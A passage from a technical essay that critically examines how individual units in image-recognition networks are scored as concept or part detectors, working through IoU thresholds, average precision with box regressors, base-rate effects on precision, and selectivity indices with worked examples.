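The threshold discards 99.5% of a filter's activations, including moderate ones that later layers also receive. A filter that responds strongly to wheels and moderately to faces could score well for "wheel" without its response to faces being detected. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, argue that such a high threshold is arbitrary and gives only a partial view. When they varied it, some types of label became more common among units and others became rarer.

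An alternative method uses standard clustering to divide a unit's non-zero activations into five ranges, then finds the best label for each range. Each label can combine up to three concepts. For a ResNet-18 network, the average IoU was 0.27 in the lowest range and 0.09 in the highest, which seems to suggest that weak activations match human concepts better than strong ones.

The labels in the lowest range are evidence against that reading. They were mostly unions of common colours, such as "black or blue or grey", and La Rosa and colleagues got the same kind of label for every range in untrained networks. They call these default labels and found them in 93% of the lowest ranges. A meaningless label can score this well by chance. If a range covers 40% of the pixels and a label covers 50%, the chance formula gives an IoU of 0.29. A score of 0.27 is therefore poor evidence in the lowest range,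 although 0.09 can be good evidence in a much smaller one.

The middle ranges are more informative. As activation increased, the labels tended to become more specific, and weaker activations often fell around whatever the strongest ones marked. One unit responded to streets in every range, but in more specific settings as activation increased. A wheel filter could similarly activate strongly on the wheel and moderately on the car body or the road, a pattern the standard threshold would hide.

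### Is 0.04 too low?

The best-known criticism of these numbers is Freiesleben's *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023). He notes that even the best units shown in the 2017 paper reach an IoU of only about 0.30, and he calls the 0.04 cut-off "surprisingly low" and unexplained. He reports that only a small fraction of ResNet's units pass it, although ResNet had the most unique detectors, and that only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit, while "airplane" matches as many as 37. He concludes that the evidence that single units represent human concepts is very weak.

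His objection to the cut-off is sound. Bau and colleagues give no reason for choosing 0.04, and a unit can pass with more than 90% of its active pixels outside the concept. La Rosa and colleagues ran the original method on ResNet-18 with ADE20K, one of the collections in Broden, and their results suggest that this is close to typical. The best labels had an average IoU of 0.05. On average, 14% of a unit's active pixels fell on the concept, and they covered 15% of the concept's pixels. Most of the labels were scenes, which fill the whole image, and this partly explains the low coverage. The average IoU for AlexNet was 0.03, below the cut-off.

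Freiesleben is less convincing when he takes an IoU of 0.30 to mean that regions and activations match "only to 30%". If a unit is active on 0.5% of the pixels (q = 0.005) and the concept covers 1.5%, the maximum IoU is 0.33. A unit that scores 0.30 then has about 92% of its active pixels on the concept, compared with 46% if the two regions were equally large. IoU alone is not enough to judge how good the best units are, so studies should also report pixel precision and recall, as La Rosa and colleagues do under other names.

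Bau and colleagues partly anticipated the objection. They report that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors in every network but not how the networks rank. This is a reasonable defence of using the score to compare networks, which was their main use for it. It does not help someone who wants to know whether a particular filter detects wheels, because the ranking can be stable even if many individual units are poorly labelled.

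The ranking of networks depends on how the detectors are counted. ResNet has the most unique detectors, but VGG comes first when the longer paper divides that number by the number of units in the layer. Zhou and colleagues prefer the raw count because it better reflects the variety of concepts in a network.

Sampling error is another reason for caution near the cut-off. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive a bound on the difference between a measured IoU and its true value:

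error ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

Here n is the number of independent cases in which the unit fires, the concept is present, or both, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. By this formula, about 4,600 such cases are needed to be 95% sure that one IoU is within 0.02 of its true value, and about 13,500 to be equally sure about 1,197 concepts at once. The bound is conservative, so fewer cases may be enough. But neighbouring pixels are not independent, so the pixels in a large photograph of one car do not count as thousands of cases.

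Yan and colleagues also resampled the probe images 100 times and relabelled units in a ResNet-50 each time. Network Dissection gave more consistent labels than CLIP-Dissect, which uses no pixel labels. Yan and colleagues suggest that information about location makes the labels more stable. However, a stable label can still describe only a small part of what a unit does.

### Machine-made masks

Outlining objects by hand takes so much work that the vocabulary has stayed small. The segmentation model in the 2020 study could mark only concepts it had learned in training. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) use a newer kind of model that accepts any list of words and assigns each pixel to the word that fits it best. A researcher interested in car door handles can add "door handle" to the list without outlining any handles.

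They tested this on 512 units of a ResNet-18, using five activation ranges instead of the single 0.5% threshold and labels of up to three concepts. In the highest range, the average IoU was 0.070 with human masks and 0.079 with machine masks. The share of active pixels on the label was 18% and 21%. In the lowest range, the scores were 0.219 and 0.212. (The results for machine masks in the third range repeat those for the second exactly, which is probably a misprint.)

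Similar averages suggest that machine masks are a workable substitute, but they do not show that the individual labels are right. If the segmentation model labels other round objects as wheels and the filter also responds to those objects, the shared error will raise the score. Checking a sample of masks by hand would help rule this out.

### Vision transformers

Network Dissection requires a map of where a unit is active. Wu and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the approach applies only to convolutional layers, because these preserve spatial information. Vision transformers also preserve some of it, since they compute a separate set of values for each image patch. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 pixel patches gives a 14 × 14 grid of values for each unit. Yan and colleagues map these values back to their patches to run Network Dissection on a transformer. The result is harder to interpret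 because of attention, the operation that relates patches to one another, through which a value at one patch may depend on something at the other side of the image.

Other recent work on transformers scores whole images instead. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) applies CLIP-Dissect, which uses unlabelled images and a list of words. CLIP-Dissect compares a unit's activations with a separate model's scores for how well each word fits each image. Because some units have no clear label, the study sets an adaptive cut-off on the similarity score. *LINE* (2026) reports the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random image with the concept activates the unit more than a random image without it. One transformer unit has an AUC of 0.98 for "white stork".

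The name "Network Dissection" is also used for methods that measure something else. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses it for sorting labelled units into broader categories. It labels units by their similarity to a text description, with a cut-off of 0.025, which is not comparable to an IoU of 0.025.

Object parts are harder to tell apart when units are scored on whole images instead of pixels. Most photographs that show a car's wheels also show its doors, windows and body, so a unit that responds to any of these can have a high AUC for "wheel". Pixel overlap can distinguish the four parts if the activation map is fine enough and all four are labelled.

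## Treating a filter as a part detector and computing average precision

Pixel overlap penalises a filter with a coarse activation map, even when the map peaks in the right place. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues avoided this by using the map only to find peaks. They trained a small model to turn each peak into a box around the part, then scored the boxes by average precision (AP), the way researchers score object detectors.

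The labels come from PASCAL-Part, a set of photographs with object parts outlined, which Chen, Mottaghi and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Detect What You Can*. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a box around each outline and merged labels that differed only in position, such as those for the front-left and back-left wheels of a car. This left 105 parts across 16 object classes.

### From peaks to boxes

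For one filter and one part, such as the wheel of a bicycle, the procedure is:

1. Crop a photograph to one bicycle, with a little background around it, and stretch the crop to the network's input size.
2. Treat every local maximum in the filter's activation map as a detection, with the activation as its confidence.
3. Take the receptive field of that position as a first guess at the box.
4. Replace the guess with a box predicted by a regressor, a small model trained for this filter and this part.
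5. Where several boxes overlap heavily, keep only the one with the highest activation.
6. Count a box as correct if its IoU with a labelled wheel is at least 0.4.
7. Rank the boxes from all the crops by activation and compute AP.

Step 4 is necessary because receptive fields are the wrong size for most parts. In AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, the field is 163 pixels wide before pooling. To reach an IoU of 0.4 with it, a part must have at least 40% of the field's area, or about a fifth of the 227 × 227 input, and few parts are that large. In the first layer, the fields are too small for most parts, since an 11 × 11 field cannot reach an IoU of 0.4 with any part whose area is more than about 300 pixels.

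The regressor is a set of four weighted sums. Its inputs are 11 numbers: the horizontal and vertical position of the field's centre (cₓ and c_y), and the nine activations in the 3 × 3 neighbourhood of the peak. If γ is the list of these 11 numbers, the predicted box is

centre = (cₓ + wₓ · γ, c_y + w_y · γ)

width = w_w · γ, height = w_h · γ

where each w is a list of 11 learned weights. To train it, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues paired activations with any labelled box that contained the centre of their receptive field. They then chose the weights that minimised the squared error, with strong activations counting for more. Each combination of filter and part has its own regressor, so the 256 filters of layer 5 need 26,880 of them for the 105 parts.

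### One average precision by hand

Suppose the crops contain four wheels and the filter produces six boxes. The table lists them from the highest activation to the lowest.

| Rank | IoU with a wheel | Result at IoU ≥ 0.4 | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | Hit | 1/1 = 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.45 | Hit | 2/2 = 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.10 | False alarm | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0.50 |
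| 4 | 0.61 | Hit | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.00 | False alarm | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.31 | False alarm | 3/6 = 0.50 | 0.75 |

Plotting precision against recall gives the precision-recall curve, and AP is the area under it. Recall rises by a quarter with each wheel found, so the area is the average of the precision at each hit, with zero for the wheel that the filter never found:

AP = (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69

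The false alarms at ranks 5 and 6 do not affect AP because there are no hits below them. Adding a hundred more at the bottom of the list would also leave AP at 0.69, so the procedure can accept every local maximum, however weak.

Small changes in the rules make a large difference:

| Change | Calculation | AP |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1 + 1 + 3/4 + 0) / 4 | 0.69 |
| A second box on the first wheel, ranked just below the first | (1 + 2/3 + 3/5 + 0) / 4 | 0.57 |
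| Boxes need an IoU of at least 0.5 | (1 + 2/4 + 0 + 0) / 4 | 0.38 |
| Boxes need an IoU of only 0.3 | (1 + 1 + 3/4 + 4/6) / 4 | 0.85 |

The second row follows a rule from *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, which describes the competition that set the standard for this kind of scoring. Under that rule, five boxes on one object count as one correct detection and four false ones. Step 5 usually removes such repeats, but two boxes on the same wheel can both remain if they overlap only slightly.

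The box rule has just as large an effect on real detectors. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2017), in *Objects as context for detecting their semantic parts*, trained a network directly on part labels. It scored 65.5% on the head, torso and legs of people when a box needed an IoU of 0.3, and 44.7% when it needed 0.5.

There is also more than one way to measure the area under the curve. *A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms* (Padilla, Netto and da Silva) describes two variants of AP that use different interpolation and give different results. The code in Detectron2, a software library for object detection, first raises the precision at each point to the highest value at that recall or beyond. This changes nothing in the example, because precision never rises from one hit to the next. An older rule, which averages the precision at 11 evenly spaced levels of recall,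 would give 0.68.

### Results for AlexNet

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues scored every filter in the five convolutional layers of an AlexNet fine-tuned for object detection. For each part, they reported the filter with the highest AP. Across the 105 parts, the best layer-5 filter for each part had a mean AP of 19.0% with the regressor and 6.1% without it. Without the regressor, the filters detected only large parts, such as a bird's torso.

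Here are some of the published scores for the best single filter, in percent:

| Part | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle body | 73.0 | 87.6 | 81.0 |
| Horse torso | 48.7 | 63.8 | 65.2 |
| Person head | 6.6 | 33.8 | 58.2 |
| Bicycle wheel | 14.2 | 49.2 | 57.1 |
| Cat head | 16.8 | 30.6 | 53.9 |
| Cat ear | 1.9 | 4.9 | 17.5 |
| Horse ear | 0.9 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Cat eye | 0.6 | 10.8 | 4.3 |
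| Person foot | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Mean of all 105 parts | 9.0 | 16.5 | 19.0 |

The mean rises with every layer, but the scores for individual parts don't always. The best filter for cat eyes is in layer 3, and the best one for bicycle wheels is in layer 4, with an AP of 60.0%. A part that scores low in layer 5 may therefore have a better detector in another layer.

Some filters also detected the same part in several kinds of object, such as the wheels of both cars and bicycles.

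Large parts tend to score higher. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found a correlation of 0.7 between a part's average size, relative to its object, and the AP of the best combination of layer-5 filters. They conclude that small parts emerge less in the network, but some of this correlation may come from the box rule. If a predicted box is 10 pixels too far to the side, its IoU is 0.82 for a part 100 pixels wide. For a part 20 pixels wide, the IoU drops to 0.33 and the box counts as a false alarm.

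The wheels of bicycles and motorbikes and the heads of people take up only about 20% of the object but still reach an AP of around 60%, so size does not fully explain AP. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues explain these exceptions by how useful the parts are for recognising the object. They blacked out each part and measured how far the network's score for the correct class dropped. This drop had a correlation of 0.65 with AP.

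It had an even higher correlation, 0.87, with the size of the part, which is not surprising given that blacking out a larger part removes more of the picture. The standard formula for the correlation between AP and usefulness with size held constant gives

(0.65 − 0.70 × 0.87) / √((1 − 0.70²)(1 − 0.87²)) ≈ 0.1

This is approximate because the published correlations are rounded, but it suggests that size accounts for most of the apparent link between how useful a part is and how well the filters detect it, even if usefulness matters for a few parts such as wheels.

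### Thirty-four parts, 71 parts or 59 parts

To count the parts that AlexNet detects, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used combinations of layer-5 filters, which an automatic search had chosen for each part. They then applied two standards:

- The combination's AP is above 30%. This holds for 34 of the 105 parts.
- The combination finds more than half of the part's instances, however many false alarms it produces. This holds for 71 parts.

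AP equals recall multiplied by the average precision of the hits. A combination that finds 60 of 100 wheels, with a precision of about 0.2 throughout the ranking, has a recall of 0.60 but an AP of only 0.12, so it passes the second standard but fails the first. To pass both with the same recall, its hits would need an average precision above 0.5. For at least 37 parts, more than half of the instances are found but AP is 30% or less.

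The recall standard is very lenient because the procedure has no activation threshold. Any filter that produces enough boxes will find many parts. The selected combinations had about 19 filters on average, and every peak in every map contributed a box. High recall therefore shows that boxes fall on the part, but the same filters may also respond across the rest of the object. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and call the combinations "weak part detectors".

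The third count is the 59 parts that passed the ten-image test with human judges. Since the judges looked at single filters, the gap between 59 and 34 exists even though the AP test allowed combinations. The published overlap between the two tests gives this table:

| | Judges recognised the part | Judges did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP above 30% | 24 | 10 | 34 |
| AP of 30% or less | 35 | 36 | 71 |
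| Total | 59 | 46 | 105 |

(The 71 parts in the second row are those that fail the AP test. It is a coincidence that the number of parts with high recall is the same.)

Most of the 35 parts in the lower left cell probably have a filter whose strongest activations are on the part but whose weaker ones, which the judges never saw, are often elsewhere. The human test also doesn't require an accurate box, and a part passes if the answer is "yes" for any one of 256 filters, so a few mistaken answers could have added parts to the count.

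The ten parts in the upper right cell are odder. Four are animal torsos and four are views of vehicles, such as the left side of a bus. The other two are the body of a bottle and the stern of an aeroplane. (The stern may be an error, because the paper's table gives it an AP of 24.4%, below the line.) The judges preferred more specific names for the torsos, and Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues do not regard the vehicle views as real parts. But most of the ten also take up much of the object, so the regressor may have found them with little help from the filters.

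### What the regressor adds

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues reasonably defend the regressor by arguing that a filter is a part detector if it consistently fires at the same position relative to the part, even when its receptive field is the wrong size. Their 2017 paper also shows that a poor conversion into boxes can produce a low score even if the network has learned the parts. They trained DeepLab V2, a network that labels individual pixels, on the same 105 parts and drew a box around each connected region that it marked. It scored only 11.6%, against 40.1% for their best network trained to predict boxes.

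But the regressor also receives the position of the peak within the crop, and all crops of an object class have a similar layout. The formula for the box's centre contains cₓ twice, once on its own and once inside γ. If the regressor learns a weight of −1 for the cₓ inside γ, the two cancel, and the box's horizontal position no longer depends on where the filter fired. The other terms can then put the box roughly where the part usually is.

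A filter that has learned nothing about torsos could score well this way. Suppose there are 100 crops of cows, each with one torso, and a box in the usual place has an IoU of at least 0.4 with the torso in 70 of the crops. Even if the activations rank these boxes at random, precision will be about 0.70 at every point in the ranking, and recall will reach 0.70. The AP is then about 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49.

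The results for layer 1 suggest that something like this happened. A layer-1 filter sees 11 × 11 pixels and can respond only to simple patterns such as edges and colours, so it cannot recognise a bottle or a horse. With the regressor, however, the best layer-1 filter reached 73.0% for bottle bodies and 48.7% for horse torsos. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues explain that the regressor enlarges the tiny fields appropriately, but then the regressor is supplying the size of the part. The mean for layer 1 with the regressor (9.0%) is higher than the mean for layer 5 without it (6.1%).

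For other parts, the regressor clearly can't produce a high score by itself. The best filter for a person's head improves from an average precision of 6.6% in layer 1 to 58.2% in layer 5, and the best one for a bicycle wheel improves from 14.2% to 57.1%. The regressors have the same form in both layers, so most of this improvement must come from what the filters respond to. The improvement from layer 1 to layer 5 is therefore better evidence of a part detector than the layer-5 score alone. By this measure, the evidence is strong for heads and wheels but weak for bottle bodies, where the improvement is only 8 points.

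Layer 1 is an imperfect control because edges and colours carry some information about parts, and it has only 96 filters to choose from. A cleaner control would be to run the whole procedure on an untrained network, or to give the regressor only the position of the peak.

In the object-context work, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues trained an AlexNet to detect the 105 parts from their appearance. Adding a module that predicted each part's location from the appearance of the whole object raised the mean AP from 22.1% to 24.7%. They describe the position of a cow's torso as very stable and that of a cat's nose as highly variable.

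### Other choices behind the scores

Cropping the images makes the test much easier. The bicycle-wheel score uses only crops of bicycles, so it doesn't fall if the filter also fires on faces, clocks and road signs. It measures how well the filter locates the wheel on a bicycle, rather than whether the filter can tell if a picture contains a wheel. The filter described earlier, which responded to wheels, legs and paws, could score well on all three parts. An AP of 57.1% for bicycle wheels is therefore weak evidence that a filter responds to little except wheels.

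Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also deliberately tested the filters on images the network had seen in training. Those images had labels for whole objects but not for parts, so the network could not have memorised the part boxes. The regressors are a bigger concern, because Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues apparently trained them on the same part boxes they used for the score. With 11 weights for each of the four outputs, a regressor cannot memorise hundreds of boxes, but the rarest parts had barely more than ten instances. Choosing the best of 256 filters on the test images also biases the score.

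The 30% threshold is arbitrary. The published table lists 27 of the 105 parts, and 10 of these have a combination above 30% in layer 5. A threshold of 25% would give 12, and one of 35% would give 8. The choice of parts also affects the result. An earlier version of the paper counted 34 of 123 parts, or 28%. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues then removed very small and very rare parts, and the count stayed at 34 but the total fell to 105, which raised the share to 32%.

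They call the 30% line "rather generous", but networks trained specifically to find these parts don't do much better. The 2017 detectors based on AlexNet had a mean AP between 22.1% and 29.5%, depending on the design. The simplest of them scored 48.5% when trained and tested on whole objects, so parts are much harder to detect than objects. The test for these detectors was also harder, because it used whole images not seen in training and required an IoU above 0.5. A score below 30% is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned nothing about a part.

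Almost every design choice favours the filters: the crops, the familiar images, the regressor, the IoU of 0.4 and the use of combinations. The main exceptions are the fixed list of labels and the need for an accurate box, which is hard to get on small parts. The count of 34 is therefore more likely to be too high than too low for large parts, but could be too low for small ones.

### Training task and depth

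Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues repeated the test with other networks, using combinations of filters in each. The table gives the mean AP, in percent, over the 105 parts. For VGG-16, it shows the last layer of each of the final three blocks.

| Network | Trained on | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet photographs, then object detection | 19.1 | 21.1 | 24.2 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet photographs | 20.0 | 21.5 | 23.2 |
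| AlexNet | Scenes | 17.5 | 17.6 | 18.1 |
| AlexNet | Object detection only | 14.5 | 16.2 | 18.2 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet photographs, then object detection | 12.9 | 21.5 | 26.1 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet photographs | 12.4 | 19.6 | 22.1 |

The network trained on scenes scored about five points lower in layer 5 than the one trained on ImageNet photographs of objects. Zhou and colleagues, who used a very different method that relied on crowd workers, also found fewer part units in a network trained on scenes. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that a network learns parts to the extent that its task requires them. The AlexNet trained only on object detection probably scored low because its training set was much smaller.

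There is little evidence that depth matters. VGG-16 did slightly better than AlexNet after training on object detection, but slightly worse when both were trained only on ImageNet. VGG-16 also has 512 filters in its last convolutional layer, twice as many as AlexNet, so the search had more candidates. AlexNet scored one point higher after fine-tuning for object detection than with ImageNet training alone, but this difference is also hard to interpret because only the fine-tuned network's training data included the test images.

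### Part tests since 2025

*PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026) has labels for 3,308 categories of part, compared with 609 in the earlier PartImageNet. It uses these labels to train and test part detectors, and reports both AP at an IoU of 0.5 and the average of AP over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The average is much stricter. The six boxes in the worked example, which have an AP of 0.69 under the 0.4 rule, would score only 0.16 on it. These newer figures are therefore not comparable with the AlexNet results, even though both are called AP.

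Other recent work tests larger pieces of a network than a single unit. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) studies vision-language models, which combine an image network with a language model. It takes the full set of values that a model computes for an image patch and checks how highly the correct part name, such as "leg", ranks among the words to which the model gives high probability. The data covers 194 part classes in 567 images. A model can do well on this test even if its information about legs is spread over many units, so a good result would not show that it has a leg unit.

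*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) checks whether a model's evidence for a part comes from that part's pixels. It replaces those pixels with the average colour and measures how much of the evidence remains. In existing vision transformers designed to explain their decisions through parts, 75–95% remained, so most of the evidence must have come from the rest of the image. In the paper's own design, which processes parts separately, 3% remained.

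AP measures only whether the predicted boxes are in the right place, so it can't show whether a filter's response also depends on the rest of the object. The receptive field of a layer-5 filter in AlexNet includes most of the crop, so the filter's peak on a bicycle's wheel could also depend on the frame and saddle. Covering the wheels and repeating the test would show how many of the detections depend on the wheels themselves.

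## How rare concepts distort selectivity scores

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues scored bicycle-wheel filters only on crops of bicycles, most of which show a wheel. Wheels are rarer in a mixed collection of photographs, so a filter that behaves the same way will have lower precision there. The drop can be very large for a concept that appears in one image in a thousand, roughly the frequency of each object class in ImageNet.

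### Precision and the base rate

Take N images with a base rate of b, and a unit with recall R and false alarm rate F. The concept is present in bN images, and the unit fires on a share R of them. It is absent from (1 − b)N images, and the unit fires on a share F of those. Precision is hits divided by all firings, so N cancels out:

precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

The imaginary wheel filter had b = 0.10, R = 0.60 and F = 20/900, so its precision was 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.02) = 0.75, as before. Suppose a researcher keeps the 100 wheel images but only 100 of the 900 others, chosen at random. The filter still fires on 60 wheel images but on only about two of the other 100, so its precision rises to 0.96 although the filter has not changed.

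| Base rate | Precision | F1 | Recall minus false alarm rate | AP of a unit that ignores wheels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.001 |

The last column follows from the formula. If a unit's activation has nothing to do with wheels, it fires on the same share of wheel images as of other images, so R = F at every threshold and precision equals b. The precision-recall curve is then flat at height b, so the area under it is also b. (In a small dataset the average AP is slightly higher, about 0.106 for 1,000 images of which 100 show a wheel.) An AP of 0.10 is therefore no better than chance when the base rate is 10%, but it is a hundred times the chance level when the base rate is 0.1%. This applies when a unit ranks whole images; boxes have a different chance level,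 because a box in a random place usually misses the part.

Informedness, which is recall minus the false alarm rate, is 0 for guessing and 1 for a unit that makes no errors. It does not depend on the base rate, because recall uses only images that have the concept and the false alarm rate uses only images that lack it. The same is true of AUC, which compares a random image that has the concept with a random image that lacks it. Both scores can still change if the dataset includes different kinds of images without the concept. For example, adding thousands of clocks and dinner plates would raise the false alarm rate of a filter that responds to round things.

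A unit can also have a high AUC but low precision. The white-stork unit from *LINE* has an AUC of 0.98. If its activations were normally distributed with the same spread for storks and for everything else, and one image in a thousand showed a stork, a threshold that catches half of the storks would have a precision of only about 21%. Oikarinen and colleagues show, in a simplified setting where only the concept's frequency matters, that rarity also affects how well a score detects faulty labels.

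### An index made from two averages

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, used a selectivity index inspired by neuroscience that needs no threshold. They wanted to know whether a network depends more on its selective units than on its other units, which they tested by ablation. The class-conditional mean activity index starts with the unit's average activation for each class of images. If μ_max is the highest of these averages and μ_other is the average across all the other classes, then

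s = (μ_max − μ_other) / (μ_max + μ_other)

A unit with the same average for every class scores 0, and a unit that is active for only one class scores 1. Solving for the ratio of the two averages gives

μ_max / μ_other = (1 + s) / (1 − s)

so an index of 0.5 means that the top class has three times the average activation of the others, and an index of 0.9 means that it has 19 times their average.

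A unit's average activation can be 19 times higher for one class than for all other images, even when many of those other images activate it more strongly. Suppose a unit has an activation of 19 on all 1,000 images of one class. Of 720,000 other images, 5% have an activation of 20 and the rest have zero. The other images average 1, so the index is (19 − 1) / (19 + 1) = 0.9. But 36,000 of them activate the unit more than any image of that class does. A threshold low enough to include every image of that class has a precision of 1,000/37,000, or less than 3%.

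*Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (Gale, Blything and colleagues, 2019) gives further counterexamples, constructed with ten classes of 100 images. A unit that responds to only one image has an index of 1, and so does a unit that responds to all 100 images of one class and to nothing else. A unit that responds strongly to every class but slightly more to one has an index of only 0.06, even though a threshold can separate that class perfectly. The index can exceed 1 in layers that allow negative activations.

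Selectivity scores also favour things that fill the picture over object parts, because Morcos and colleagues average a filter's activation over its whole map before computing the index. Suppose the wheel filter reaches 50 at two of its 169 positions in a photograph of a car and 0 at the rest, but 5 at every position in a photograph of gravel. The car averages 0.6 and the gravel averages 5, so the filter would score as selective for gravel.

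Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that the index is an imperfect measure of the information in a unit, since a unit with a little information about every class would score low. They repeated their analyses with mutual information, which can detect such units, and got similar results. They studied selectivity only for classes, not for features such as parts.

### AlexNet measured in several ways

Gale and colleagues compared the index with other scores on the same AlexNet units. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through the network and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They examined 233 units in the last convolutional layer (conv5), 2,738 in the first fully connected layer (fc6) and 2,239 in the second (fc7). To approximate the top-60 precision of Zhou and colleagues without crowd workers, they calculated the share of a unit's top 60 images that belonged to the same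 ImageNet class.

In fc7, only 14 units had a precision above 0.9, but 1,487 units, about two thirds of the sample, had an index above 0.9. The 2019 paper, which used the same sample of units, also gives averages for each layer:

| Layer | Index for the top class | Index for the second class | Precision in the top 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 9.6% |
| fc6 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 12.1% |
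| fc7 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 15.4% |

An average fc7 unit therefore looks highly selective for two classes at once. One unit had an index of 0.813 for "maypole" and 0.808 for "chainsaw", but the most common class among its top images was "orangutan", which made up 14% of them.

A much stricter score is recall at perfect precision. To compute it, go down the unit's ranking, count the images of the top class until the first image of any other class, and divide by the total number of images in the top class. The best hidden unit in the study, fc7.255, reached only 8%. It responds to monarch butterflies and has a reported precision of 0.97. (That figure probably refers to the top 100 images. One wrong image in the top 60 would limit recall at perfect precision to 59/1,241, or about 5%.)

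A single mislabelled or unusual photograph near the top of the ranking can reduce this score to almost nothing, however well the unit separates the remaining images. Even AlexNet's output units, which are trained to recognise specific classes, score low. In 2019, Gale and colleagues tested these units on images that the network had classified correctly and found an average recall of about 5% at perfect precision. The "goldfinch" unit was among the best in the layer, with a recall of 8.4%.

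The network succeeds because it compares the outputs for different classes on one image, while this score compares one output across images. After softmax, which turns an image's outputs into probabilities, the goldfinch unit scored 95.2%. A recall of 8% at perfect precision is therefore poor evidence that a hidden unit is a bad detector, since a unit trained to detect its class does no better before softmax.

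Selectivity scores also disagree in networks other than AlexNet. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not*, compared four ways to identify face-selective units in a VGG-16 network trained on both faces and objects. A face selectivity index, which requires a unit to respond roughly twice as strongly to faces as to other things, picked out up to 20% of the units in a layer. Two statistical tests and d′, the difference between two means relative to their spread, each picked out at most 3%.

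These percentages count every position in an activation map as a separate unit. When Lado and Dobs combined the positions of each filter, d′ selected the most filters, up to 35%. They also trained classifiers to tell 100 people apart, using equal numbers of filters chosen by each measure, and all four sets worked about equally well. The measures therefore differ greatly in how many units they select, even when the filters they select carry similar information about faces.

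### The monarch butterfly unit

Unit fc6.1199, the monarch unit described earlier, has an index of 0.92 and a precision of 0.98 on its top 60 images, but a recall of only 0.05 at that threshold. The top 100 images include 36 more monarchs, which raises recall to 0.08. The unit's activation on monarch images averages 39.2 and reaches 95, but its most common value is zero. The network classified all 1,241 monarch images correctly, including the 72 on which this unit did not activate, so it can recognise a monarch without any activity from this unit.

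Gale and colleagues also looked for the threshold at which each unit's informedness is highest. For fc6.1199 the maximum is 0.82, and they report that over 99% of the images above that threshold are not monarchs. The base-rate formula shows how both can be true. Take R = 0.90 and F = 0.08 as illustrative rates, since their difference is 0.82. Monarchs make up 1,241 of 721,536 images, so b = 0.0017 and

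precision = (0.0017 × 0.90) / (0.0017 × 0.90 + 0.9983 × 0.08) ≈ 0.02

That is about 1,100 monarchs among 58,700 firings. With equal numbers of monarch and non-monarch images, the same rates would give a precision of 0.92.

Choosing the threshold by informedness is likely to give low precision for any rare class. Informedness weights 1% of the monarchs (12 images) the same as 1% of the other images (about 7,200), so lowering the threshold to catch one more monarch raises the score as long as it adds fewer than 580 false alarms. The false alarm rate would have to be about 0.16%, one-fiftieth of the rate in the example, for half of the firings to be monarchs at a recall of 0.90.

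The paper's mislabelled false alarm rates, which are really false discovery rates, include a value of 0.02 for the top-60 threshold. That is simply one wrong image out of 60, and the actual false alarm rate there is one in 720,295. (Even as a false discovery rate, "over 99%" is slightly too high for fc6.1199. With an informedness of 0.82 and no response to 72 monarchs, the most it could be is about 98.7%.)

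This mistake affects the paper's conclusion that the most selective units have a poor hit rate, a high false alarm rate or both. At its best threshold, the unit with the highest informedness, another monarch unit, fires on at least 91% of monarchs and at most 9% of other images. By the usual definitions, that is a high hit rate and a low false alarm rate. Gale and colleagues are right that most of its firings are on other images, but this is partly because ImageNet has a thousand classes. The same unit would look far more precise on a dataset where monarchs were common.

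### An airplane unit with a lower score

In the same year, Bau and colleagues used similar evidence to argue that a unit is an object detector. Their airplane unit had a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of R and 1 − F, so the unit's informedness is 2 × 0.856 − 1 = 0.71, lower than the 0.82 of the monarch unit that Gale and colleagues refused to call a detector.

The plot makes the unit look even better because it shows activations for equal numbers of airplane images and other images, 1,000 of each. If the unit has a recall of 0.856 and a false alarm rate of 0.144, its precision on that sample is 0.86. In the full ImageNet collection, where airplanes are two of the 1,000 classes, its precision falls to about 1%.

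The two groups disagree more about which question to ask than about how such units behave. Informedness is the right score for testing whether a unit's activation carries information about airplanes, but judging how likely a picture is to contain an airplane when the unit fires requires precision, measured at the base rate of the images in question. Bau and colleagues do not cite Gale and colleagues, so their paper is not a reply to the criticism.

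### Three bus units

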